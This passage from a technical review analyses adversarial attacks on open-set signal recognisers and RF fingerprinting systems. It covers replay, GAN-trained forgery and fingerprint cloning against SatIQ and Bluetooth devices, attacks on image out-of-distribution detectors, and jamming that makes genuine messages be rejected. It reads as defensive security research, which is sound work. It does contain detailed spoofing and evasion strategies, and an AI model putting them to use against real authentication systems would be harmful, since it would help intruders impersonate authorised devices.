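AUROC also fell, dropping by more than 15 points to below 0.5 for centre loss, CGDL and OpenGAN, so these recognisers tended to rank the attacked unknown signals as more familiar than the known ones. Resetting the threshold cannot correct this ranking. OpenMax started from a lower AUROC and lost about 10 points under the iterated attack.

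The attack worsened recognisers that were already poor. Without it, the best of the four still missed two thirds of the unknown signals, so an intruder using one of these modulations could usually get in without a perturbation. The choice of classes partly explains this, since QAM16 is closely related to QAM64 and the points of BPSK are also points of QPSK. Yang and her co-authors give no false-alarm rate or threshold for these figures, so it is unclear whether a stricter setting would have caught more.

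The drop still matters to a monitor that examines many windows from the same sender. Suppose it raises an alarm if it rejects any of ten windows, and treat the windows as independent. With OpenMax, the chance of an alarm is about 93% without the attack and 13% with it. (The same rule would multiply false alarms, which is why the missing false-alarm rate is a real gap.)

The attacks seem to have been weaker than they could have been. On CGDL, a one-step attack did slightly better than an iterated one, although an iterated attack with a sensible step size should do at least as well. On OpenGAN, signals crafted against a different recogniser did much better than signals crafted against OpenGAN itself. The figures for CGDL and OpenGAN are therefore upper limits on what they would reject under a good attack, and do not show that either is more robust than OpenMax.

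### How large a budget of 0.06 is

Yang and her co-authors describe the perturbations as small but do not say how they scaled the signals. On the public dataset's scale, a typical value in a window is 0.0625. A one-step change of 0.06 to all 256 values then has an energy of $256\times0.06^2\approx0.92$, against 1 for the signal. The perturbation would be almost as strong as the signal, and much stronger than in earlier attacks on modulation classifiers. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), a study of attacks on an ordinary closed-set classifier, uses a perturbation budget 20 dB below the signal, which is a one-step change of about 0.006 per value on the same scale.

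If Yang and her co-authors instead rescaled each window so that a typical value was 0.5, the same budget would be about 18 dB below the signal, which is a reasonable attack. The choice of scale matters because neighbouring levels of QAM16 are about 0.056 apart on the public scale, so a change of 0.06 held through a whole symbol could turn one symbol into another. An intruder would then have fooled the monitor by destroying the message or by sending a signal that is no longer really QAM16.

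Under the one-step attack, rejection by OpenMax and CGDL began to rise again once the budget passed 0.06. A large single step can overshoot, and the iterated attack showed no such rise. With centre loss, rejection fell to nearly zero at a budget of only 0.04 under the one-step attack, and it dropped sharply at even smaller budgets under the iterated attack, so not every result depends on the largest perturbations.

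The study also used only simulated signals, one nearly noiseless SNR, and direct injection, and it did not measure bit errors. It shows that the four rules have no built-in resistance to a gradient attack, but not how often a radio sender would succeed.

### Transfer between rejection rules

Yang and her co-authors also tested each set of altered signals on the other three recognisers, which corresponds to an attacker who does not know which rule the monitor uses. They describe the rows of their results table as the source of the attack and the columns as the recogniser under test. But the table has one no-attack figure per row, which makes sense only if each row is a recogniser under test, and their conclusion that signals made against CGDL transfer best is true only if the columns are the source. The table below gives the results for the iterated attack, taking their columns as the source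 and their rows as the recogniser under test.

| Recogniser tested | No attack | Made against OpenMax | Made against centre loss | Made against CGDL | Made against OpenGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 23.3% | 1.3% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 26.3% |
| Centre loss | 25.7% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 26.3% |
| CGDL | 33.3% | 65.3% | 56.0% | 13.7% | 73.7% |
| OpenGAN | 33.7% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 8.6% |

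Seven of the 12 transferred attacks raised the rejection rate. Some of the increases are small enough to be chance. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/600, which suggests a test on 600 unknown signals, so a rate near one third would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The increases for CGDL are far too large to be chance, since it rejected a third of ordinary unknown signals and between 56% and 74% of those altered to fool another rule.

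A likely reason is that the other attacks ignore reconstruction error. They raise a class score or a discriminator's output by adding structure that no known signal contains, which CGDL's autoencoder then fails to reconstruct. An attacker who guesses the wrong rule can therefore make a signal easier to catch. Attackers who include the reconstruction term avoid this, and their signals also transferred to OpenGAN, which rejected only 1% of them. Yang et al. suggest that adding more constraints to the loss would improve transfer further.

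This gives a defender a weak reason to combine rules that measure different things and to keep the combination secret, because the same CGDL recogniser rejected only 14% of signals from an attacker who knew about both checks.

### OpenMax and its class averages

OpenMax was supposed to be harder to fool than softmax. Bendale and Boult had argued that a crafted image would have to match the expected scores of every other class, and Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, built an attack that does exactly this. It changes the input $x$ until the network's activations $z(x)$ come close to a target $t$, by lowering:

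$$\ell=\tfrac12\lVert t-z(x)\rVert^2$$

The experiments used two targets on an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The first was an artificial pattern with 100 for the wanted class and −100 for all the others. The second was the wanted class's mean activation vector, which OpenMax uses to judge whether an input belongs to that class. For each of 12 starting images, the attack tried to reach every other class within 500 steps and stopped as soon as the classifier gave the wanted label.

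Four of the 12 images had no recognisable content, and OpenMax rejected all four before the attack. The attack made OpenMax accept them as the intended class in 73% to 82% of attempts with the artificial target and in 95% to 98% with the class average. The other eight images were photographs from known classes, and the class-average attack succeeded on them at least 97% of the time.

Rozsa and his co-authors also scored how closely each altered image resembled the original, counting a failure as zero. OpenMax was significantly harder to fool than softmax when the attack used the artificial target, which ignores how OpenMax works. They found no significant difference (p = 0.741) when the attack used the class average, which takes this into account.

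The comparison favours the attacker because it omits one step of the full OpenMax rule, which also rejects an input whose winning probability is below a threshold. The attacks stopped at the first success, which often left the winning class with a low probability. For example, an image of a stingray that OpenMax had recognised with 92.2% confidence became a "goldfish" at 28.9%. An attacker could keep going after the label changes, and the changes to the images were small enough to leave room for this, but Rozsa and his co-authors did not measure how much more perturbation this would take.

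The same attack would be easier to aim at a modulation recogniser with eight known classes than at one with 1,000. It would test OpenMax better than the loss in OSAttack, although that loss cut rejection to 1.3%. They also conjectured that an attacker could use the average of a few correctly classified examples instead of the exact class average. If so, an intruder who had the network but not its OpenMax settings would need only a few recordings of each known modulation.

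### Making known signals look unknown

OSAttack covers only false familiarity. For false novelty the attacker may have to lower many class scores at once, so Enevoldsen and colleagues tried, among others, a loss that falls when any score falls, even if the score is already negative:

$$\ell=\sum_{k}e^{z_k}$$

One study tested image classifiers trained on 20 classes, with 180 others as unknown, and measured familiarity by the largest raw class score. Without an attack, AUROC was 0.83. When the attacker knew which images came from known classes, one-step attacks cut it to 0.12 for false familiarity (making unknown images look known) and 0.34 for false novelty (making known images look unknown). Iterated attacks cut it to 0.01 and 0.06, respectively. False novelty was harder to induce, but the difference gave real protection only against one-step attacks.

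Another test used an attacker who applies the same kind of change to every image without knowing which ones belong to known classes. Raising all scores barely changed AUROC, because the scores of known and unknown images rose together. But the attack pushed the median score above 99% of the original scores, so a radio operator using a threshold chosen beforehand would accept most unknown images as known.

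A radio intruder always knows that its own signal is unknown to the classifier, so it matches the informed case. A jammer that disturbs everything on the band is closer to the uninformed case, in which false novelty attacks damaged the ranking more than false familiarity attacks of the same size.

It is unclear how a system should treat a known signal that someone has tampered with. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticizes earlier detectors for treating every manipulated input as unknown. For access control, rejecting a tampered signal may be the safe choice, but it would help an opponent who wants to shut out legitimate devices. An opponent can also cause such rejections by planting a backdoor during training. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (2024) describes a trigger that lowers a classifier's confidence on known inputs until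 it classifies them as unknown, or makes unknown inputs pass as known.

Attacks on radio fingerprinting that target legitimate devices usually try to get them misidentified, and the published counts cover wrong identifications, not rejections. Albousayri and Hamdaoui note that two of these attacks also assume the attacker knows the exact sequence the classifier will see. In July 2026 they called the vulnerability of fingerprinting to such attacks largely unexplored. There is even less work on the open-set version, for which *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* lists four earlier studies. Nobody seems to have tested false novelty attacks on an open-set radio recogniser, or OSAttack on any hardened recogniser.

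### Hardened detectors for images

Image researchers have gone further with this task, which they usually call out-of-distribution detection: deciding whether an input comes from the same source as the training data. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) showed that small changes could make detectors reject known inputs or accept outside ones. It proposed ALOE, which trains the network on altered versions of both known images and images from other sources. The paper reported that ALOE raised AUROC under attack by 58 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

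Two years later Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, retested ALOE and other detectors, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 steps out of 255 instead of the 1 that ALOE's developers had allowed. The known images came from CIFAR-10 and the unknown ones from eight other collections. The table gives the AUROC under iterated attacks on the detector itself.

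| Detector | No attack | Known images attacked | Unknown images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained network with OpenMax | 0.984 | 0.346 | 0.291 | 0.004 |
| OpenGAN on network features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| ALOE with softmax confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD, their own method | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

OpenMax on a strong network did far better than any radio result so far without an attack, but far worse than chance under attack. Its good score on ordinary unknown inputs did not protect it. ATD, which trains an OpenGAN-style discriminator on altered inputs, was the only one of the four methods to stay well above 0.5 throughout.

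Azizmalayeri and colleagues also explain why some earlier defences had looked robust. The developers of one, OSAD, had tested the detector with attacks aimed at the classifier. Repeating that test gave an AUROC of 0.813, but attacking the detector directly gave 0.544. Transferred attacks also overstated robustness. With both known and unknown images altered, attacks made on other detectors left ATD's AUROC between 0.865 and 0.928, while the direct attack reduced it to 0.693. The attack algorithm matters too. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), several detectors on an ImageNet network kept an AUROC of about 0.66 to 0.74 under one-step attacks but fell to about 0.002 under iterated ones.

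*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) argues that hardening a classifier does not automatically harden the detector, using a small example with two known classes and two groups of outsiders in a plane. Training on altered known points protected those points but still let outsiders be accepted as known, while training on altered outsiders left the known points unprotected. Only training on both protected both. The full comparison used CIFAR-10 as the known images. The rows below cover the hard case, where the unknown images come from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in other classes.

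| Training method | No attack | Known attacked | Unknown attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, no attacks in training | 0.906 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| ATOM (attacks on outsiders only) | 0.914 | 0.033 | 0.498 | 0.001 |
| TRADES (hardens the classifier) | 0.717 | 0.573 | 0.586 | 0.445 |
| ATD | 0.801 | 0.536 | 0.605 | 0.350 |
| HALO | 0.834 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.489 |

ATOM clearly shows the gap from the small example. TRADES fits the example less well, because it resisted both kinds of attack better than we would expect from the example, though it performed poorly without an attack. HALO, which trains on both kinds of altered input, performed best under attack, but its ordinary AUROC was about 7 points lower than that of plain training on outsiders.

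Even HALO was no better than guessing when an opponent altered both the known and the unknown images. The "unknown attacked" column covers an intruder who alters only its own signal, and the result there depends heavily on how similar the unknown images are to the known ones. HALO scored 0.675 against CIFAR-100 and 0.874 against pictures of textures. The radio equivalents of CIFAR-100 are an unknown QAM16 next to a known QAM64, or a rogue device of the same model as a registered one. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) therefore argues that the artificial unknown inputs used in training should lie close to the known classes. If they lie farther out than the real unknown inputs, the boundary can settle too far out, and a small perturbation is then enough to move a real unknown input across it.

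A newer method leaves the network as it is. It starts from an observation in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) that small changes to an input move the score less for known inputs than for unknown ones. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add random noise to 25 copies of an input and score each copy. They take the median score $m$ and the typical spread $\sigma$ around it (the median distance from the median), with high scores meaning familiar, and combine them:

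$$S=\min(S_{95},m)+\max(0,\,m-S_{95})\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\Big)$$

$S_{95}$ is the value that 95% of known inputs exceed, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Only inputs that already look familiar get a bonus, and the bonus is larger if their scores are stable.

On CIFAR-10, false familiarity attacks with a budget of 8/255 cut the AUROC of ordinary softmax confidence to 0.04, while the best version of the new method, ROSS, kept 0.59. At 5% false alarms, ROSS still detected only 18% of the attacked unknown images, against about 60% of unaltered ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known images, no version got above 0.45. More noise makes ROSS more resistant but less accurate on unaltered images, and at the largest noise level tested, one version scored only 0.59 with no attack.

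Most of these tests attacked the underlying score, not the combined score that ROSS uses to decide. Stoica and colleagues did attack ROSS itself, at half the largest budget and with 5 noisy copies instead of 25, but this attack was about 3 AUROC points less effective than the one that ignored the defence. They argue that random noise blurs the gradient, so the simpler attack finds a better direction. They may be right, but an attacker can use either attack, and when an attack designed around the defence does worse than one that ignores it, the designed attack usually needs more work, as it did with CGDL and OpenGAN.

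## Testing with impostor transmitters

The experiments in the previous section fed altered inputs straight into a classifier. An impostor has to send a radio signal, and its own transmitter distorts that signal. Many researchers think this is why fingerprints are hard to forge. The experiments below measure how hard forgery is, beginning with attackers who only play back a recording. Nearly all the experiments concern fingerprinting, where the attacker wants a receiver to mistake its radio for an authorised one. They are most informative about open-set recognition when the receiver could reject signals, which several of the receivers could not do.

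### Replaying a recording

In a replay attack, the attacker records an authorised device and transmits the recording. In the notation used earlier, a genuine signal from device $k$ arrives as $\mathcal{R}(h*\mathcal{F}_k(x))+n$. A replayed signal arrives as:

$$y=\mathcal{R}\Big(h_2*\mathcal{F}_a\big(\mathcal{R}_a(h_1*\mathcal{F}_k(x))+n_1\big)\Big)+n_2$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_a$ and $\mathcal{F}_a$ are the distortions from the attacker's receiver and transmitter, $h_1$ is the path from the device to the attacker, $h_2$ is the path from the attacker to the victim, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the noise at each receiver. The replayed signal still contains the authorised device's fingerprint $\mathcal{F}_k$, but it also contains the attacker's two distortions and the effects of an extra path. Replay works to the extent that these additions are small.

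Danev, Luecken and colleagues made one of the first attacks on this kind of identification in 2010. According to *SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), they duplicated the transmitters' fingerprints by replaying messages with an arbitrary waveform generator, a laboratory instrument that can output almost any waveform. *Watch This Space* (2023) quotes a manufacturer's price of about $125,000 for a suitable generator, while a basic kit built around a cheap software radio costs about $500. Most later studies therefore examine what an attacker can do with ordinary software radios.

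Early results were reassuring. In simulations for *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing* (2019), a deep-learning classifier accepted 7.89% of other transmitters' ordinary signals and 36.2% of replayed signals. The study had only one authorised transmitter, and Karunaratne and colleagues criticise it for giving little information on how it simulated the fingerprints.

*Watch This Space* tested replay attacks on real hardware against SatIQ, a system that checks messages from the Iridium communication satellites and can reject them. Iridium has 66 satellites with 48 transmitters each. The messages SatIQ uses all begin with the same bits, so differences between recordings of this header come from the hardware and the path through the air. SatIQ records the header at 25 million samples per second, or 1,000 per symbol, to capture the fast changes between symbols.

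A network turns each header into a list of features $u$. SatIQ then compares $u$ with the features $u_j$ of $m$ stored messages from the transmitter that the new message names as its sender:

$$s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(1-\frac{u\cdot u_j}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}\right)$$

The score $s$ is near 0 when the features point in the same direction, and SatIQ rejects the message when $s$ exceeds a threshold. An engineer can add a new satellite by storing a few of its messages, without retraining the network.

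The experimenters attacked SatIQ by playing recorded satellite messages through a high-end software radio into its receiver over a cable, so the attacker didn't face the noise and fading of a real radio path. The AUROC was 0.788 with one stored message and 0.946 with 32. The table gives the results with 32 stored messages at several thresholds.

| Genuine messages rejected (false alarms) | Replays rejected (detection) |
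|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 19.5% | 95% |
| 32.8% | 99% |

*Watch This Space* describes 10% false alarms and 85% detection as good enough for practical use, especially if the operator averages over many messages in a session. Averaging would reduce random errors, but it would not help against a radio whose distortion happens to resemble the satellite's, because that resemblance is the same in every message.

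SatIQ was much worse at telling satellite transmitters apart than at detecting replayed signals, with an AUROC of 0.698 when it used 16 stored messages. This is probably because a software radio distorts the signal in ways that no Iridium transmitter does, while the satellites' transmitters share the same design and differ only by manufacturing variation. The good result against replay is therefore evidence about attackers with software radios, and an attacker whose equipment was closer to the satellites' own would probably be harder to detect.

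*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) reports a far higher success rate for replay, 95.96%. The testbed used six software radios of the same model as four authorised transmitters, one attacker and one receiver, in a laboratory with no direct path between any transmitter and the receiver. A convolutional network learned to identify the four authorised radios from raw I/Q samples.

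The 95.96% figure is difficult to interpret. The network was a closed-set classifier, so the replays should have succeeded at impersonating some device 100% of the time. The figure probably measures how consistently the replays of a given device received the same label. The paper also describes the attack data as recordings made at the attacker's radio and does not describe a second recording at the victim's receiver. If the experimenters tested the network on the first recordings, the test left out the distortion from the attacker's transmitter, which is the main obstacle to replay.

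The same experiment shows how ordinary distribution shift can look like an attack. The network was 99.95% accurate in training, but two hours later, with the transmitters in new positions, it misidentified device 4 as device 3 in 98.71% of cases. The paper attributes these errors to the network itself, because the radio paths in the training and test recordings had little in common (their correlations were well below 0.5).

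### Imitating the message format

An attacker can do even less work by sending frames in the authorised devices' format from its own radio, with that radio's own fingerprint. The six-radio study calls this naive impersonation. It tested a network trained on devices that all sent the same fixed frame against an attacker that sent either that frame or frames with random data. The table shows which authorised device the network classified as the sender.

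| Attacker's frames | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 | Device 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same frame as in training | 1.86% | 0% | 0.09% | 98.06% |
| Random data | 13.8% | 0.49% | 48.03% | 37.68% |

The attacker got in every time with either kind of frame, since both rows add up to 100%. The paper treats the fall from 98.06% to 48.03% as a drop in the attacker's success, but the random frames only spread the attacker's signals over more identities. That matters only if the attacker wants the privileges of one particular device rather than any access at all.

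The study then added the simplest rejection rule, a softmax confidence threshold of 0.95. The system rejected about 21% of the attacker's frames in one case and 5% in the other. The paper's table lists the higher rate for the fixed frame, but its text lists it for the random frames.

The arithmetic supports the text, provided both tests used the same recordings. Without a threshold, the system assigned 48.03% of random frames to device 3, and adding a threshold can't increase that share. With the threshold, 52.4% of the accepted random frames went to device 3. If the system had rejected only 5.13% of random frames, device 3 would have received $0.9487\times52.4\%=49.7\%$ of all random frames, which is above the 48.03% limit. If the system rejected 21.19%, the share is 41.3%, which is possible. So the attacker who copied the expected frame probably got through about 95% of the time, and the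 attacker who sent random data about 79%.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this threshold, only the remark that rejections of the authorised devices' signals were also rare.

The paper's explanation is that the network learned the receiver's surroundings and the pattern of the frame as well as the fingerprints. Signals that reach a fixed receiver tend to pass through the same few reflections, so an impostor's signal shares these features with the training data. This would explain why the network trained on a fixed frame stayed accurate on authorised devices at another time but still accepted the impostor with such high confidence. However, the evidence is limited to one attacking radio and four authorised ones. Four known classes give a network little information about what to reject, and the study tested no rejection rule except softmax confidence.

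### Learning from accept and reject decisions

In the attack by Karunaratne and colleagues described earlier, the attacker uses the receiver's "accept" and "reject" replies to train a small network that distorts its signal. Before the network was trained, the receiver accepted fewer than 10% of the attacker's signals at moderate and high SNRs, and close to none in the simplest channel. After training, it accepted nearly all of them at 20 dB and above.

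This took 25,600 replies in their main example because of how the attacker assigns credit. The network chooses the distortion one sample at a time, but each reply applies to a whole signal of 256 samples. To judge the choice at sample $t$, the attacker keeps the samples up to $t$, has the network complete the rest again, transmits the result and observes the reply. One round of training therefore needs a reply for each of the 256 samples.

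Nearly all of the attacker's first 256 attempts fail, so a receiver that counts rejections per sender could detect the attack within the first round from a few hundred rejections. Spacing the attempts over a day, as Karunaratne and her co-authors suggest, hides them from a check on the rate of attempts but not from a running total. An attacker could evade the running total by changing its address between attempts, if the network allows new addresses to try.

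The simulation also helped the attacker by assuming that the attacker was close to the authorised transmitters and that all of them were far from the receiver. The receiver therefore could not tell them apart by the paths their signals took through the air.

They also tested whether the attacker had learned to reproduce an authorised device's fingerprint. If it had, its signals should fool any good fingerprinting network. They trained two copies of each of three kinds of authenticator on the same authorised devices, and let the attacker learn against one copy at a time. These use rejection rules described earlier: a single known-or-unknown output, a classifier with an extra outsider class, and one binary classifier per device. The table gives the share of the attacker's signals that each authenticator accepted.

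| Authenticator tested | Attacker trained against known-or-unknown, copy 1 | Attacker trained against known-or-unknown, copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known-or-unknown, copy 1 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Known-or-unknown, copy 2 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Extra outsider class, copy 1 | 51.4% | 27.6% |
| Extra outsider class, copy 2 | 55.2% | 89.3% |
| One-vs-all, copy 1 | 54.8% | 21.7% |
| One-vs-all, copy 2 | 44.9% | 35.9% |

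Karunaratne et al. conclude that the attacker learned adversarial noise rather than a fingerprint. The table supports this, since success dropped from nearly 100% to between 22% and 89% when the kind of authenticator changed. Even at 22%, an intruder can expect to get in after a few attempts. Results also vary a lot between copies of one design. The same signals passed one copy of a classifier with an outsider class 27.6% of the time and another copy 89.3% of the time, so a designer who tested only the better copy would badly overestimate the protection.

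The experimenters repeated the attack with eight cheap software radios, using six as authorised transmitters, one as the impostor and one as the receiver. All the transmitters sent the same 256-sample sequence. More of the impostor's signals passed as the allowed distortion increased, in line with the simulation at moderate SNRs. Across the simulation and radio tests, the experimenters report success above 90% under suitable conditions.

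### Cancelling the attacker's own fingerprint

Smailes and colleagues took the replay attack on SatIQ a step further by training a network to undo what the attacker's radio does to a signal. They used a generative adversarial network whose generator adjusts a satellite message. The adjusted message passes through a real pair of software radios before the discriminator judges it. The attacker needs no access to SatIQ for this training. A device called a channel emulator, placed between the two radios, imitated the fading and echoes of a satellite link, so the experimenters didn't have to broadcast anything. (The same training yields a detector of forgeries as a by-product.)

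It matters whether the message is changed before or after transmission. An earlier attempt used gradient descent to add a correction after the message had passed through the radios. SatIQ accepted fewer than 10% of those forgeries until the correction was almost strong enough to replace the signal, and only slightly more than 30% even then. The generator changes the message before transmission, so its training takes the radio's distortion into account.

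The table compares plain replay with the trained attack. An equal error rate of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Path to the receiver | AUROC, replay | AUROC, trained attack | Equal error rate, replay | Equal error rate, trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 0.655 | 0.622 | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Rural, direct line of sight | 0.789 | 0.648 | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Dense city, no line of sight | 0.789 | 0.788 | 26.4% | 26.5% |

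Training the attack in the rural channel lowered SatIQ's performance most of the way to random guessing. Over the cable, training added little because plain replay already worked well. In the city channel, training had almost no effect because the echoes dominated the attacker's distortion and the generator could not consistently undo them. The trained attack worked almost as well with other radios of the same model, so an attacker could train once and use the result on several radios.

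These figures come from comparing each message with a single stored one. The earlier study found that SatIQ does much better with 32 stored messages. Smailes and colleagues suggest comparing with several messages as a countermeasure, but they did not report the trained attack against the 32-message version. The choice of attacking radio may also matter a great deal. Plain replay over a cable, with one stored message, gave an AUROC of 0.788 in the 2023 study and 0.655 in the later one, which used a different replay set-up.

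An attacker can also change the stored messages that the receiver uses for comparison, rather than its own fingerprint. SatIQ's stored messages need replacing now and then. On messages recorded 16 days after the training data, its AUROC for telling satellites apart was 0.580 with the old stored messages and 0.615 with new ones. Smailes and colleagues considered a receiver that replaces its stored message whenever it accepts a noticeably different one. They computed a sequence of messages, each close enough to the current stored message to be accepted and each a little closer to the attacker's fingerprint. By the end, the receiver accepted the attacker's transmitter and rejected the original one.

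This attack demonstrates, on a different system, the gradual drift that seemed possible for the self-updating phone system described earlier. The attack took more steps as the acceptance threshold became stricter, and eventually failed. It was harder still to keep the original transmitter accepted as well, which would make the change less obvious. The demonstration was entirely digital and assumed knowledge of the network's weights, and Smailes and colleagues say it is still unclear whether an ordinary software radio could deliver such messages. They suggest preventing incoming messages from triggering an update, for instance by updating manually or by choosing at random among recent messages.

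### Copying the target's imperfections

In July 2026, Albousayri and Hamdaoui presented an attack that forges a device's fingerprint. The attacker records the target device, estimates its hardware flaws, and builds a new signal with the same flaws and any message the attacker chooses. Replaying a recording can only repeat the message that the target sent.

The method describes a Bluetooth transmitter by eight numbers, including the carrier frequency offset, the imbalance between the $I$ and $Q$ branches, constant offsets in each branch, and small errors in how the transmitter shapes its pulses. Nobody knows the true values for a given device, so a network cannot learn them from labelled examples. Albousayri and Hamdaoui instead combined a network that estimates the numbers with a fixed formula that builds a signal from those numbers and a message. Training adjusts the network until the rebuilt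 signal matches the recorded one, so the recording takes the place of labels. A second version of the attack also refines the rebuilt signal with gradients from a surrogate classifier.

The impersonation attack was tested on up to 31 identical Bluetooth boards, with separate software radios recording the devices for the victim and the attacker. With 12 enrolled devices and direct injection, the victim's classifier named the device that the attacker was imitating more than 97% of the time at all three levels of access, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* had reported success rates over 95% for the collusion attack in simulations, but that attack needed full access in the Bluetooth tests.

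The attack's success rate fell steadily as the victim enrolled more devices. With all 31 enrolled, the two versions of the attack succeeded between 39.6% and 50.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for guessing. Albousayri and Hamdaoui attribute the fall to devices with similar flaws, which the classifier itself confuses and which are more common in a larger group.

The attacker did not need to know which part of the transmission the victim examines. In one test, the attacker estimated the flaws from the first half of the recorded signal while the victim identified devices from the second half, and the attack's average success dropped by only 8.5 to 13.7 points. Changing the victim's network also had little effect, except that a recurrent network, which processes the samples in sequence, was harder to fool.

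#### Over the air

Albousayri and Hamdaoui also transmitted the forged signals in four settings: over a cable, at 1.5 metres with a clear line of sight, at 1.5 metres with a metal reflector in the way, and at 7 metres amid many reflections. The SNR fell from about 38 dB over the cable to between 9 and 13 dB at 7 metres, and the forgeries succeeded less often as it fell.

The attacker's radio mainly added a carrier frequency error of around 870 Hz and slight constant offsets. An attacker can measure these errors in advance and subtract them from the forged signal. This raised the attack's success by up to 20%, bringing it close to the results with direct injection. The transmitter's distortion therefore protects the classifier less than the argument about replay implies, at least when the distortion is stable enough to measure.

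#### The phase derivative

The victim's choice of input made a larger difference than its choice of network. Albousayri and Hamdaoui trained victims on five kinds of input and found that the attack did best against raw I/Q samples, almost as well against a combination of magnitude, phase and spectrum, and worse against two inputs based on the logarithm of the spectrum. It did worst against the phase derivative, which is the change in the signal's phase from one sample to the next:

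$$\mathrm{PD}[n]=\phi[n+1]-\phi[n]$$

The phase derivative ignores the signal's amplitude and any constant phase offset, which cancels in the subtraction. A carrier frequency offset of $f$ hertz adds the same amount, $2\pi f/f_s$, to every value, where $f_s$ is the number of samples per second. The phase derivative also gave the best accuracy on legitimate devices when the receiver or channel changed, so the added resistance did not reduce accuracy in these tests. It was still the hardest input to attack when the experimenters sent the signals by radio.

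Albousayri and Hamdaoui call this strong robustness against their class of attack. However, the attacker did not know about the phase-derivative input and trained its surrogate classifier on raw samples throughout. An attacker who expected the phase derivative could train a surrogate on that instead. The mismatch can't fully explain the result, because the attack still did well against the combined input, which also differs from raw samples. The phase derivative is a promising input, but its resistance to an attacker who adapts to it has not been tested.

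#### No option to reject

The victim in all these tests was a closed-set classifier. A success rate of 97% means that the forged signal resembled the target more than it resembled the 11 other devices. It does not show that the signal was close enough to the target to pass a rejection rule. The fall to between 40% and 50% with 31 devices came from the classifier naming the wrong authorised device. Albousayri and Hamdaoui infer that an attacker content to pass as any enrolled device could easily compromise such a system. That is true, but a closed-set classifier would assign even random noise to an enrolled device.

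An open-set classifier might or might not reject the forged signals. They reproduce only the eight modelled flaws, which do not include the nonlinearity of the target's amplifier. Over the air, they carry the nonlinearity of the attacker's amplifier instead. A rule based on reconstruction error or distance from the class centre might detect the difference. But those eight flaws were enough to rebuild recorded signals accurately, so the difference may be too small to measure at an ordinary SNR. Testing the forged signals on a one-vs-all network or an autoencoder would settle the question, and the study's Bluetooth recordings are public.

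### Interfering with another transmitter's signal

Some attackers add a second signal on top of the sender's. In a 2025 study of attacks on LoRa fingerprinting, Ma and colleagues used a universal perturbation, like the one Sadeghi and Larsson used against modulation classifiers. They computed the perturbation from ten devices and applied it to a system trained on ten others, with a different network and on different days. They also delayed the start of the perturbation, because a real attacker has to detect a packet before interfering with it. The system misidentified up to 81.7% of packets, compared with about 0.4% under random noise of the same power.

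As the power of the pattern rose, errors levelled off at 90%. A strong pattern makes the network name the same device for every packet, and with ten devices, a tenth of the packets really come from that device. The network's weaknesses determine which device it names, so the attack is better suited to causing confusion than to gaining a particular device's privileges. The attack used direct injection, and the classifier had no option to reject a signal.

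In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues transmitted interference to attack systems that turn a recording of the radio band into a picture and use image-recognition networks to find drone signals in it. A separate transmitter sent a repeating waveform designed to hide one model of drone and leave the others visible. They designed the waveform directly as a radio signal, which avoids having to convert an altered picture back into something a radio can send.

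With the drones 3 to 7 metres from the receiver, five detectors missed 0.2% to 9.6% of the target drone's signals without interference and 71.5% to 100% with interference. Under interference, they missed at most 18.3% of the other drones' signals. The experimenters computed the interference waveform on substitute detectors with the same designs as the ones under attack, so the attacker did not need the actual weights. The tests took place in an office with the drones switched on but not flying, so they provide little evidence about the effects of range or movement.

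These detectors treat everything that scores below a confidence threshold as background. An attack that pushes a known drone's score below that threshold resembles false novelty, except that the operator gets no "unknown" alarm to investigate. A monitor that reports strong signals it can't identify would handle this attack better than one that discards them.

Smailes and colleagues ran the closest radio test of false novelty on a system that can reject inputs. They computed a jamming signal that makes SatIQ reject genuine satellite messages. SatIQ isn't quite an open-set recogniser, because it checks a claimed identity instead of choosing among known classes, but the effect on an operator is the same. With the threshold set to accept 95% of genuine messages, jamming at about a thousandth of the satellite signal's power or less raised the rejection rate to 50%. Ordinary noise needs about half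 the signal's power to do the same.

One jamming signal worked on many messages and transmitters. It did not need exact alignment to the satellite signal's phase, and simulated fading made little difference. The attacker needed either the network's weights, which are public in SatIQ's case, or a good substitute. Smailes and colleagues put the jamming well below the noise floor, where an operator would have trouble seeing it.

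## Testing detectors of manipulated signals

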